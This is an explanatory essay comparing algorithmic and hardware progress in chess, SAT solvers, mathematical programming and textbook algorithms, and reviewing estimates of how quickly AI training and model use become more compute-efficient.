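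| Factoring | Digits in the largest number factored | About 5.5 digits a year |
| Physics simulation | Effective computing speed | About half from hardware |
| Operations research | Time to solve a set of planning problems | Some programs doubled in speed each year |
| Machine learning | Accuracy in speech, translation and vision | Shrinking gains in percentage points |

Grace found that, on a logarithmic scale, gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. If faster machines sped up a task by a factor of 100, better algorithms sped it up by a further factor of 10 to 100. Most improvements were small, and they added up to a fairly smooth curve over several years.

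The evidence is better for some fields than for others. The physics figures come from a report that argued for more large simulations, so there was a reason to pick impressive examples. In factoring, the record computations used about 10,000 times more processor time by the end of the period than in 1990, and Grace could not work out how much of the progress came from better methods. Grace trusts competitions more, because the organisers choose the problems before anyone knows the results.

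### Chess

The best chess programs gained around 50 Elo points a year for four decades. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results against each other. A program rated 50 Elo points above its opponent should score about 57% of the available points in their games, and one rated 500 above should score about 95%.

Estimating hardware's contribution requires knowing how many rating points a chess program gains from extra speed. A program can search about one level deeper on a machine six times as fast. In the 1970s Ken Thompson had versions of his program Belle play each other at different search depths. Each extra level added about 200 points for weaker versions, but less once the rating passed 2,000.

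Chess programmers on internet forums estimate that doubling processor speed adds about 60 rating points. If speed doubles every two years, hardware accounts for 30 of the 50 points gained each year and better programs account for the other 20. Other comparisons in Grace's report suggest that a doubling adds 30 points or less, which would mean that better programs account for most of the progress. Grace concludes that the estimates are very noisy but consistent with an even split between hardware and programs.

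Comparisons on equal hardware show more directly that the programs improved. Rybka 1.1 was the best chess program of 2006, and the later Rybka 4.1 was rated about 200 points higher on the same hardware. But even good records can combine the effects of better programs and faster computers. One Swedish rating list shows a large jump in 2008, when its organisers moved to faster computers and a new version of Rybka took the lead.

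### SAT solvers

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. For example, if a solver sets A to true in the formula "(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)", the second part forces C to be true and the third then forces B to be false, which makes the whole formula true. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs and software, using formulas that can have many thousands of variables. Even 100 variables allow about $10^{30}$ combinations, so a solver can't try them all.

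In the early 1990s, the leading solvers made a guess, followed its consequences and backed up when they reached a contradiction. In the late 1990s, programmers added conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). When a CDCL solver reaches a contradiction, it identifies which guesses caused it and adds a rule against that combination. For example, if making P true and Q false always leads to a contradiction, the solver adds "not P or Q" and avoids that combination for the rest of the search.

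Grace compared 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in consecutive SAT competitions between 2007 and 2011. The best solving time fell by about 19% a year on average, whereas computers that double in speed every two years would cut it by 29% a year. Progress was faster on hard problems. Times fell by 24% a year for problems that had taken more than 100 seconds, but by only 9% for those that had taken less than one second.

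Examples chosen afterwards can make progress look much faster. The SAT researcher João Marques-Silva collected some to illustrate the field's progress, including a problem that took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996. Another problem in the collection went unsolved in every year he listed.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested programs and machines separately. They found a 1999 Pentium III that could still run modern software, then gave 200 problems to three old solvers and three new ones, with 15 minutes for each problem. For each group, the table shows how many problems at least one solver solved.

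| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 87 | 124 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 124 | 198 |

Over twenty years, better programs and better machines each raised the number of problems solved by 37. The average new solver on the old computer solved 94 problems, slightly more than the 80 solved by the average old solver on the new computer. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware.

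However, the two changes together added 111 problems, 37 more than the sum of their separate gains of 37 each. Neither change alone accounts for the extra 37, much as in Davidson's example of new training methods that gain more from a larger budget. One reason may be that programmers write solvers for the machines of their time. The winner of a 2019 SAT competition solved 195 problems on the new computer but only 77 on the old one, where both of the other new solvers solved more. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its designers tuned it heavily for modern hardware.

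### The 43-million-fold speedup

Linear programming finds the best plan when the goal and the limits are all simple sums. A furniture maker might use it to decide how many tables and chairs to build for the most profit, given a fixed supply of wood and labour. Airlines and energy companies solve problems of this kind with millions of quantities to decide.

In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology used linear programming to argue that better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. Sherry and Thompson, in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, quote the council's example, from the mathematician Martin Grötschel. With the computers and algorithms of 1988, one production-planning model would have taken 82 years to solve. In 2003 it took about a minute, which is about 43 million times faster. Faster processors contributed a factor of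 about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

Those factors built up over 15 years, so the yearly rates are

$$1{,}000^{1/15} \approx 1.6 \qquad\qquad 43{,}000^{1/15} \approx 2.0$$

The speedup from algorithms is 43 times as large as the speedup from hardware, but their yearly rates of improvement are much closer. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 61% of the total speedup and hardware for 39%.

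One model can't show how fast algorithms improve in general, and Grace thinks Grötschel very likely chose this one because its speedup was large. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) compared old solvers on an old computer with new solvers on a new one, and the speedup varied widely between problems. One problem ran 33 times faster, while another ran almost 44,000 times faster, taking under three seconds instead of more than 32 hours.

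Koch and colleagues therefore used many test problems and measured hardware and algorithms separately. To measure hardware, they ran one old program on a Pentium III and on a modern processor, which was about 20 times as fast. To measure algorithms, they ran old and new solvers on the same modern computer and took the fastest result from each generation.

They did this for linear programming and for mixed-integer programming, in which some quantities, such as the number of warehouses to build, must be whole numbers. The table compares their averages with Grötschel's model.

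| | Hardware | Algorithms | Algorithms, per year | Algorithms' share (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grötschel's model, 1988–2003 | 1,000 | 43,000 | 2.0 | 61% |
| Linear programs, 2001–2020 | 20 | 9 | 1.12 | 42% |
| Mixed-integer programs, 2001–2020 | 20 | 50 | 1.22 | 57% |

The shares are fairly similar, but the rates differ. At 1.22 times a year, speed doubles in about three and a half years instead of one. Some of the factor of 50 probably also depends on hardware, because the new solvers could use eight processor cores at once and nearly all the old ones could use only one.

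The average also leaves out the problems that the old solvers could not finish, where Koch and colleagues see the greatest progress. On a standard set of 240 mixed-integer problems, the old solvers could not finish 149 within a day, even on the modern computer. The new ones solved those 149 in 104 seconds on average. The speedup on these problems can't be calculated because nobody knows how long the old solvers would have needed. If a researcher counts each failure as the full time allowed, the average speedup on the whole set is 37 with a limit of one hour and 335 with a limit of one day. With a heavy penalty for failures, it rises to 8,125.

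Koch and colleagues describe a typical life cycle for a hard problem. An unsolvable problem almost always becomes solvable because of a better algorithm. After that, algorithms and hardware both reduce the time it takes to solve, until the problem is easy and only hardware helps.

Other studies report faster progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites a test of 1,892 mixed-integer problems on which solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years. Part of the difference comes from the periods studied. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) describes a nearly tenfold speedup from one version of a commercial solver to the next in the late 1990s, just before the period Koch and colleagues studied. The speedup came when the solver's developers added cutting planes, which are extra limits that rule out fractional answers without ruling out any whole-number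 ones. For example, if $2x \le 3$ and $x$ must be whole, the solver can add $x \le 1$.

A chart in the Lovász essay labels the jump "Mining Theoretical Backlog". Ralph Gomory published his version of cutting planes in 1958, about 40 years before programmers made them work well in a commercial solver. The idea came from mathematics, as did the Newton–Schulz iteration in Muon, but the timing of the speedup depended on engineering.

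### Textbook algorithms

Linear programming had attracted decades of commercial effort, so its algorithms may have improved unusually fast. Sherry and Thompson (2021) took a broader sample in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, collecting algorithms from 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers. They grouped the algorithms into 113 families, each containing those that solve the same problem. The family for sorting by comparison, for example, has 18 members. They included only families discussed in a textbook and left out algorithms that give approximate answers.

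They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if the number of steps in the worst case grew more slowly with the size of the input, $n$. For example, one problem is to find which run of neighbouring numbers in a list has the largest sum. In the list −2, 3, −1, 4, −6, 2, the answer is 3, −1, 4, which adds up to 6. Adding up every run separately takes about $n^3$ steps. In 1982 Kadane found a method that takes only about $n$ steps. It goes through the list once, keeps a running total, resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, and records the highest total so far.

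The value of such a discovery depends on the size of the problem. Compare an algorithm that takes $n^2$ steps with one that takes $n \log_2 n$:

| Size of input | $n^2$ | $n \log_2 n$ | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | About 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | About 20 million | 50,000 |

The algorithms are the same in both rows, but the improvement is 500 times as large in the second, so there is no single figure for how much better the new algorithm is.

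Sherry and Thompson found that nearly half of the algorithm families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year, usually because a new method avoided the exponentially many steps that the old one needed. The share of families that improved faster than hardware was 18% for inputs of 1,000 items, 30% for a million and 43% for a billion. The median family improved by 6%, 15% and 28% a year at those three sizes, and would improve faster than hardware only at about a trillion items.

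These yearly rates are averages over long periods with few discoveries. Kadane's method arrived five years after Ulf Grenander posed the problem, and nobody has improved on its growth rate since. Grace found smooth progress, but measured different things, mostly whole programs or the best results in a field. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* attributes the steady trend in mixed-integer solvers partly to averaging over many problems. If each small change helps a few problems, the average can rise steadily while individual problems improve in jumps.

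Sherry and Thompson's focus on the worst case also leaves out much practical progress. They count a move from one exponential method to another as no effective improvement, so they would score CDCL solvers at zero, because these still need exponential time on the hardest formulas. Yet Vassilevska Williams and Williams (2024) note in *Some Improved SAT Algorithms* that programs often solve practical SAT problems very efficiently, and Fichte and colleagues measured large gains in SAT solving.

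### Proven and conjectured limits

Some algorithms have stopped improving because nothing better is possible. Kadane's method reads each number once, and no method can be sure of the answer without reading them all. Sorting by comparison has a less obvious limit. Three items can be in six orders, and each comparison has only two outcomes, so two comparisons can distinguish at most four orders, and a third is sometimes necessary. By the same argument, any such method needs roughly $n \log_2 n$ comparisons to sort $n$ items in the worst case, and merge sort achieves this.

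For most hard problems, nobody has a proof like that. Researchers instead assume that one well-studied problem is hard and show that others must then be hard too. One such assumption was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each part of the formula joins three variables or their negations. According to the hypothesis, there is some constant $c > 0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least

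$$2^{cn}$$

steps in the worst case, where $n$ is the number of variables. Researchers might keep finding algorithms with a smaller $c$, but they could never get it down to zero. A stronger version, known as SETH, covers formulas with longer parts.

In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions*, a 2016 post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow argued that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) or similar assumptions soon. They remained unrefuted until October 2026, when OpenAI announced that its AI had proved the Exponential Time Hypothesis false, which also refutes SETH. Anthropic released a separate refutation, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which one of its Claude models had found. Both companies provided computer-checked proofs in Lean.

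Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the main term in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as

$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The exponent grows more slowly than $n$, so for large enough formulas the algorithm beats $2^{cn}$ however small the positive constant $c$ is. But the advantage appears slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant set to 1, the exponent is about $0.97n$ for a million variables. It falls to $0.66n$ only at $2^{100}$ variables, more than any computer could store.

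In theory this changes a great deal, because many results had the form "if the hypothesis is true, this problem has no fast algorithm". Those results are still logically valid, but they are no longer evidence that the problem is hard. One example is edit distance, the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one text into another. Known methods take about $n^2$ steps, and SETH implied that no method could be much faster. Researchers now need to find either another reason to believe that or a faster algorithm. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) explains that the refutation leaves open whether P equals NP, which asks whether problems such as SAT have algorithms whose number of steps grows only as a fixed power of $n$.

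Practical solvers are no faster. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that, with the settings in OpenAI's paper, the algorithm only tries every combination until a problem reaches $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. (Szeider also worked on the experiment with the old Pentium III.) Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat CDCL.

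So SAT solvers became much faster while the theoretical limit seemed to hold, and got no faster when it was disproved. Theoretical and practical progress may be similarly separate in matrix multiplication. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI's AI lowered the exponent to about 2.25, a much larger drop than in the previous three decades. But as with the earlier records, a lower exponent alone is no reason to expect faster training.

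### What carries over to machine learning

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reviews these older fields and finds that better algorithms often had the same effect as doubling computing power every one to two years. That rate is an uncertain baseline for AI because other estimates are slower. Koch and colleagues' averages imply a doubling every three and a half years for mixed-integer programs and every six years for linear programs, and nearly half of Sherry and Thompson's algorithm families hardly improved. AI probably belongs toward the faster end because it receives heavy investment, though this is a judgement about effort that these studies did not measure.

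As in older fields, the gain from a better algorithm in AI depends on the size of the problem. Gundlach and colleagues argue that a method that gains little on a small language model training run may gain much more on a large one. The warnings about selection and time limits also apply, since a researcher can make a new model look almost arbitrarily more efficient by choosing a target that is unusually difficult for the old one.

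The comparison fails when a new method improves quality as well as speed. Two linear-programming solvers that finish the same problem find equally good plans, so only their speed differs. A better method for language models can also improve the result, so researchers who study efficiency fix a score and measure the compute needed to reach it. But the tasks that people care about keep changing. In 2026 they ask AI agents to complete software projects that would take a person a day, which no 2019 language model could have done at any speed. There is no valid speedup factor for such tasks, just as there is none for the 149 problems that the old solvers could not finish.

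Even the apparent direction of progress depends on how one measures quality. A five-point gain in accuracy removes a tenth of the errors if it starts from 50%, but half of them if it starts from 90%. Grace found that gains in machine learning, measured in percentage points, diminished steeply, and quoted the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who said in 2012 that language and vision software tended to level off well below human ability. The same report includes an email from Yann LeCun about AlexNet, which had just cut the error rate on ImageNet to 15% when its rivals were at 25%. LeCun credited an old method, a large dataset, months of trying out tricks and a "ridiculously efficient implementation" on graphics chips.

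Graphics chips suit the dense arithmetic of neural networks, but mathematical solvers mostly handle tables made up largely of zeros, and according to Koch and colleagues, none of the leading solvers used these chips as of 2020. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that the chips now help with linear programs, but for years machine learning benefited from hardware improvements that did little for solvers. The roughly even split between hardware and algorithms in the older fields may therefore understate how much of AI's progress came from hardware.

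## How fast the training of AI models becomes more efficient

Koch and colleagues could measure the gains from better algorithms directly by running old and new solvers on the same computer. The equivalent for language models would be training one with the methods of 2019 and the compute of 2026. That would be very expensive and produce an outdated model, so companies have little reason to do it. Researchers have mostly relied on records of models that developers trained for other purposes, and in those records the models trained with newer methods usually also used more compute.

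### Two ways to measure it

One way to measure how fast training becomes more efficient is to hold a level of performance fixed and track the least compute any model has needed to reach it. Suppose a model first reaches a score of 40 in January 2024, using $10^{24}$ FLOP. Another reaches it in July with $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, and a third in January 2025 with $10^{23}$. The compute needed has fallen tenfold in a year. Researchers plot such records on a logarithmic scale and take the slope of the line through them as the rate of progress. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI essay on software progress, calls this the "lines on a graph" approach.

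This approach assumes little about how performance depends on compute, but it uses only the few models that set records. It is also sensitive to bad data. Companies often don't publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it, and a model whose compute they underestimate is more likely to look like a record.

The other way to measure the rate is to fit a scaling law with a term for calendar time to many models. The time term captures the improvement that differences in model size and data don't explain. This gives a single rate, averaged over many levels of performance. Ho points out in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* that this method needs a lot of data, and that the assumed scaling law is unlikely to be exactly true.

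### The early estimates

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown took the accuracy that AlexNet had reached on ImageNet in 2012, re-implemented later networks, and measured how much compute each needed to match it. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year ($44^{1/7}$). The rate depended heavily on the task. *Algorithmic progress in language models* cites another of their results, in which a transformer from 2017 matched a translation system from 2014 with 61 times less compute, a gain of nearly 4 times a year.

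In *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a formula to about a hundred image-recognition models. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every nine months, which makes training about 2.5 times as efficient each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time ran from 4 to 25 months.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied the same approach to text in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a scaling law that treats model size and data separately, and let both parts of the loss shrink over time:

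$$L = E + A\,N^{-\alpha}\,e^{-r_N t} + B\,D^{-\beta}\,e^{-r_D t}$$

As in the simpler scaling law, $L$ is the loss and $E$ is its floor. $N$ is the number of weights in the model and $D$ is the number of pieces of text in its training data. The term with $N$ is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights, and the term with $D$ is the extra loss from having limited data. The constants $A$ and $B$ set the size of those terms, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how quickly they shrink as developers add weights or data. $t$ is the model's publication date, counted in years from a reference year, and $r_N$ and $r_D$ measure how quickly the terms shrink each year when $N$ and $D$ stay the same.

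The rate of progress in using data depends on the ratio of $r_D$ to $\beta$. Suppose $r_D$ is 0.025, so the last term shrinks by about 2.5% a year without any extra data. If $\beta$ is 0.05, a developer using the old methods would need $e^{0.025/0.05}$, or 1.65, times as much data to get the same reduction. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the developer would need only about 5% more. An estimate of $\beta$ that is too low will therefore lead to an overestimate of progress in methods.

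Training compute is roughly $6ND$, so savings in weights and in data multiply. If the number of weights needed halves every $T_N$ months and the amount of data every $T_D$ months, the compute needed halves every $T_C$ months, where

$$\frac{1}{T_C} = \frac{1}{T_N} + \frac{1}{T_D}$$

With halving times of 24 months for weights and 12 months for data, the compute needed would halve every 8 months.

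Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected more than 400 language models tested on standard text datasets, and found all the necessary information for about 231 of them, from 2012 to 2023. They tried around 90 versions of the formula. For each version, they left out one model at a time, fitted the formula to the others, and checked how well it predicted the omitted model's loss. The version they chose had no floor $E$, because they could not estimate it precisely from the data.

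"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, which is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency per year. The March 2024 version gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The NeurIPS version later that year kept the 8-month estimate but widened the interval to 2 to 22 months, at 90% confidence, which corresponds to a yearly gain of anywhere from 1.5 to 64 times. Between the two versions, the estimate from the paper's preferred formula alone fell from 8.4 months to 6.1.

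Their estimate implies a 22,000-fold saving from 2014 to 2023. They never observed even a 10,000-fold saving in their data, partly because nobody in 2014 was training language models with huge amounts of compute. But some newer methods may also help little in small training runs, so the 22,000-fold figure is not good evidence that a tiny modern model could match a huge old one. They also tested whether progress had sped up after each of several cut-off years. Only 2017 showed a pronounced difference, which they did not consider strong evidence of a speed-up.

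### Better laboratories and bigger training runs

The formula assumes that all models published on the same date use equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this is hard to believe, since it would mean that Anthropic, xAI and university researchers all had equally good algorithms in 2025. Differences in algorithm quality would hardly bias the estimates if they were unrelated to how much compute or data a laboratory uses, but laboratories probably choose those amounts partly based on how good their algorithms are.

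The error can go either way. If the laboratories with the best methods also have the most data, the fit attributes their low losses entirely to the data, even though they come partly from the methods. It then overstates the value of data and understates progress. But if a laboratory with excellent methods can stay ahead of its rivals with a modest amount of data, it may see no reason to use more. Large datasets will then often go with worse methods, and the fit will understate the value of extra data and overstate progress.

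Whitfill thinks the estimated rate of progress could be too high or too low, but offers some evidence that it is too high. In experiments that keep the algorithms fixed and vary the data, $\beta$ is about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in the fit by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. Because the rate of progress has $\beta$ in the denominator, their estimate could be about nine times too high. If the same correction applied to weights as well as data, the halving time would rise from 8 months to 6 years, and the yearly gain would fall from 2.8 times to about 1.1 times.

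Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the studies may differ for many other reasons. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data. Whitfill also ran simulations with the real dataset sizes and dates but invented losses, setting the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The fitted rate was 16.5% when better methods went with more data (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they went with less (a correlation of −0.5). The exact numbers depend on how much the simulated laboratories differ.

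Ho accepts in the Epoch AI essay that this is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" to the 2024 estimate. Researchers could address the problem by running experiments in which they assign the compute or the algorithm themselves. They could also look for something that changes how much compute laboratories use without affecting their algorithms, as a late delivery of chips might.

### Estimates from benchmark scores

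The loss on a fixed collection of text shows nothing of what post-training adds, so later studies mostly use benchmark scores. Individual benchmarks are poor for this, because the best models often approach full marks within a year or two. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025, Ho, Jean-Stanislas Denain and colleagues therefore put many benchmarks on one scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

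$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If enough other models have taken both tests, the formula can compare two models that never took the same one. The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

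To turn capability into compute, they needed to know how much capability extra compute provides when the methods stay the same. They assumed that

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b$$

where $F_m$ is the model's training compute, $k$ is the value of extra compute and $b$ is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated $k$ from three families of Meta's Llama models. Each family contains models of different sizes with the same training recipe, so comparing them should avoid the confusion that Whitfill describes, at least for $k$.

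The average $k$ was 0.168, and $b$ rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. A year of progress was therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6. The estimates differed considerably among the three families. The estimate was about 4 times a year for Llama 2 and about 20 for Llama 3.1, and Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain the difference. Across the families, the plausible range was 1 to 50 times a year.

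Other methods gave different answers with the same data. Estimating $k$ from all the models, rather than from model families, lowered the rate to 2.7 times a year. Fitting compute and time in one regression raised it to 20 times. Tracking the least compute needed to reach fixed levels of performance gave a median of 10 times, with results from 2 to 400. A single pair of models can badly distort such results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. Repeating that gain every month would multiply efficiency by $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, in a year.

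In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimated the rate of catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Using models from 2023 to 2025 and compute estimates from Epoch AI, Scher tracked the least compute needed to reach a series of levels on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The median across levels was a 16-fold reduction per year. An average that gave more weight to the levels Scher trusted most was about 60-fold.

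The estimate for one level was nearly 30,000 times a year, which shows how noisy the method is. A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba makes the general range more believable. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to roughly 40 times a year. Considering other evidence too, Scher guesses that the overall rate of catch-up is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

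In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) addressed differences between laboratories more directly. They studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Their formula has separate terms for training compute, the period of release and the developer. Between early 2023 and late 2024, the improvement shared by developers was equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of 7.5, or by a factor of roughly 3.5 per year.

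Their results support Whitfill's premise that models from the same period are not equally well made. Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, while DeepSeek's were only about twice as efficient. Even among major developers' models, after adjusting for the company and the period, the most efficient tenth got at least 41 times as much from their compute as the least efficient tenth. A term for each developer controls for lasting differences between companies, but it can't correct for a company that improves its methods and changes its compute at the same time, so some bias may remain.

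Estimates from the same data also depend heavily on the method. Mertens and colleagues tracked the smallest training run that reached a low score of 15%, adjusted for guessing. Among major developers, the compute needed fell 50-fold in about two years, or about 7-fold a year. When small developers were included, it fell almost 8,000-fold.

### Estimates from prices

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of using models, not of training them. It multiplied archived prices from April 2024 to October 2025 by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that each model read and wrote while taking a benchmark. The number of tokens matters because a reasoning model can be cheap per token but write so many that each answer is expensive. Earlier estimates that used only the price per token found that prices fell by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year.

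They then fitted

$$\ln(\text{price}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln\!\left(\frac{y}{1-y}\right) + \beta_2 t$$

where $y$ is the benchmark score as a fraction and $t$ is time in years. $\beta_1$ captures how much more a better score costs, and $\beta_2$ captures how quickly the price of the same score falls. If $\beta_2$ is −2.3, for example, the price falls tenfold each year. In the main analysis they left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score.

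The price of reaching a given score on science and mathematics tests fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The data for the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified included only 21 prices, too few to establish that there was any progress. Prices fell much faster for high scores than for low ones. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the price fell by a factor of about 31 a year in the highest range of scores but only 1.7 in the lowest.

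Prices can fall because companies accept smaller profits or because chips become cheaper. To reduce the effect of profits, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which any company can download and run, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. They then adjusted for the fall in hardware prices. The remaining decline was a factor of about 3 per year, which they attribute to algorithms. Like the estimates from training, this figure is what is left after removing other known causes, so it includes anything else that made the models cheaper to run.

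The table compares the estimates. The ranges in brackets are of more than one kind, and the rate for Mertens and colleagues is converted from their 7.5-fold gain.

| Study | Period | What it holds fixed | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet | 1.7 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss on standard texts | 2.8 (1.5–64) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 2023–2025 | Capability across 38 benchmarks | 6 (1–50) |
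| MIRI (Scher) | 2023–2025 | Level on an index of ten benchmarks | 16–60 |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025 | MMLU-Pro score, allowing for the developer | About 3.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2024–2025 | Score on one benchmark, measured by price | 5–10, of which about 3 from algorithms |

### Why the rates differ

The compute needed to train a model can change separately from the compute needed to run it. If a developer halves the number of weights ($N$) and doubles the training data ($D$), training compute stays about the same, because it is roughly $6ND$. If the smaller model performs as well as the larger one, each answer takes about half as much compute. A reasoning model can match a larger model by writing more before it answers, which saves training compute but uses more compute per answer. Scher's method counts the saving in training compute and ignores the extra compute for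 running the model, whereas the price study includes its cost.

Efficiency gains also depend on whether a developer is catching up or setting a new record. A developer that is catching up can use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The Epoch AI essay gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier language model, BERT, for about 3% of the training compute. There is no saving if BERT's own training is counted. A company building the most capable model in the world has no better model to learn from, so catch-up rates are weak evidence of how fast it could advance with a fixed amount of compute.

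Distillation doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. Ho, Denain and colleagues left known distilled models out of their main estimate, and including them changed the rate from 6 times a year to about 5. However, companies often don't disclose whether they used distillation, so the main sample may still have contained some distilled models.

The estimates also treat post-training differently. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues left it out, since they measured only the loss after pretraining. Benchmark scores include its benefits, but public compute figures usually omit the compute it uses, which makes training look more efficient than it is. Scher believes that post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining for most of the models in the sample. By one estimate in the Epoch AI essay, early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain in efficiency on some science and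 mathematics benchmarks. Such a gain raises the measured rate in the year it arrives, but the rate will stay high only if developers keep finding similar gains.

Developers can also tune models to benchmarks, which would inflate the rates estimated from benchmark scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks on which leading companies report results with benchmarks on which they don't. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The best models gain about 0.55 units a year, which suggests that tuning explains only a little of the measured progress, although companies could also be improving skills that both groups of benchmarks test.

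Nearly all these estimates include gains from better data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish gains from better text from gains from algorithms that learn more from the same text. Hernandez and Brown's networks all learned from the ImageNet pictures, so better data contributed little or nothing to the 44-fold gain. That may be one reason their rate is the lowest in the table.

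### How much the numbers can support

In the Epoch AI essay, Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 10 each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This includes post-training compute and better data. Ho reached the figure by judgement from the published estimates, not by calculation, and says it might change from one day to the next.

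The main argument that training becomes at least several times more efficient each year is that quite different methods all give a rate that high. Individual models also fit this rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used the same training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge. Ho calculates that this implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

But a gain of 10 times a year is hard to reconcile with what developers are known to have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model should be about a million times as efficient. Ho doubts that the differences in their design could account for so much. Muon, one of the more successful recent changes to training, had a compute-equivalent gain of 1.1 to 1.7 in careful tests. Developers would need about seven improvements a year with a gain of 1.4 each to reach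 10 times. Ho suspects that much of the difference comes from better data and from methods that help more in larger training runs. Experiments on individual methods support the second explanation.

Agreement between estimates is also weaker evidence than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, lists three with similar halving times: 8 months for the 2024 estimate from loss, 6 months for Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about 4 times a year, and 7½ months for the hardware-adjusted estimate from prices. The first covers pretraining up to 2023 and the third covers the cost of running models in 2024 and 2025, so they could easily have differed even if both were accurate.

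Published rates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), and this uncertainty greatly affects forecasts. Tadepalli simulated whether AI that does AI research could make progress keep accelerating with no additional compute or human researchers. It did in 49% of all simulations, but in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

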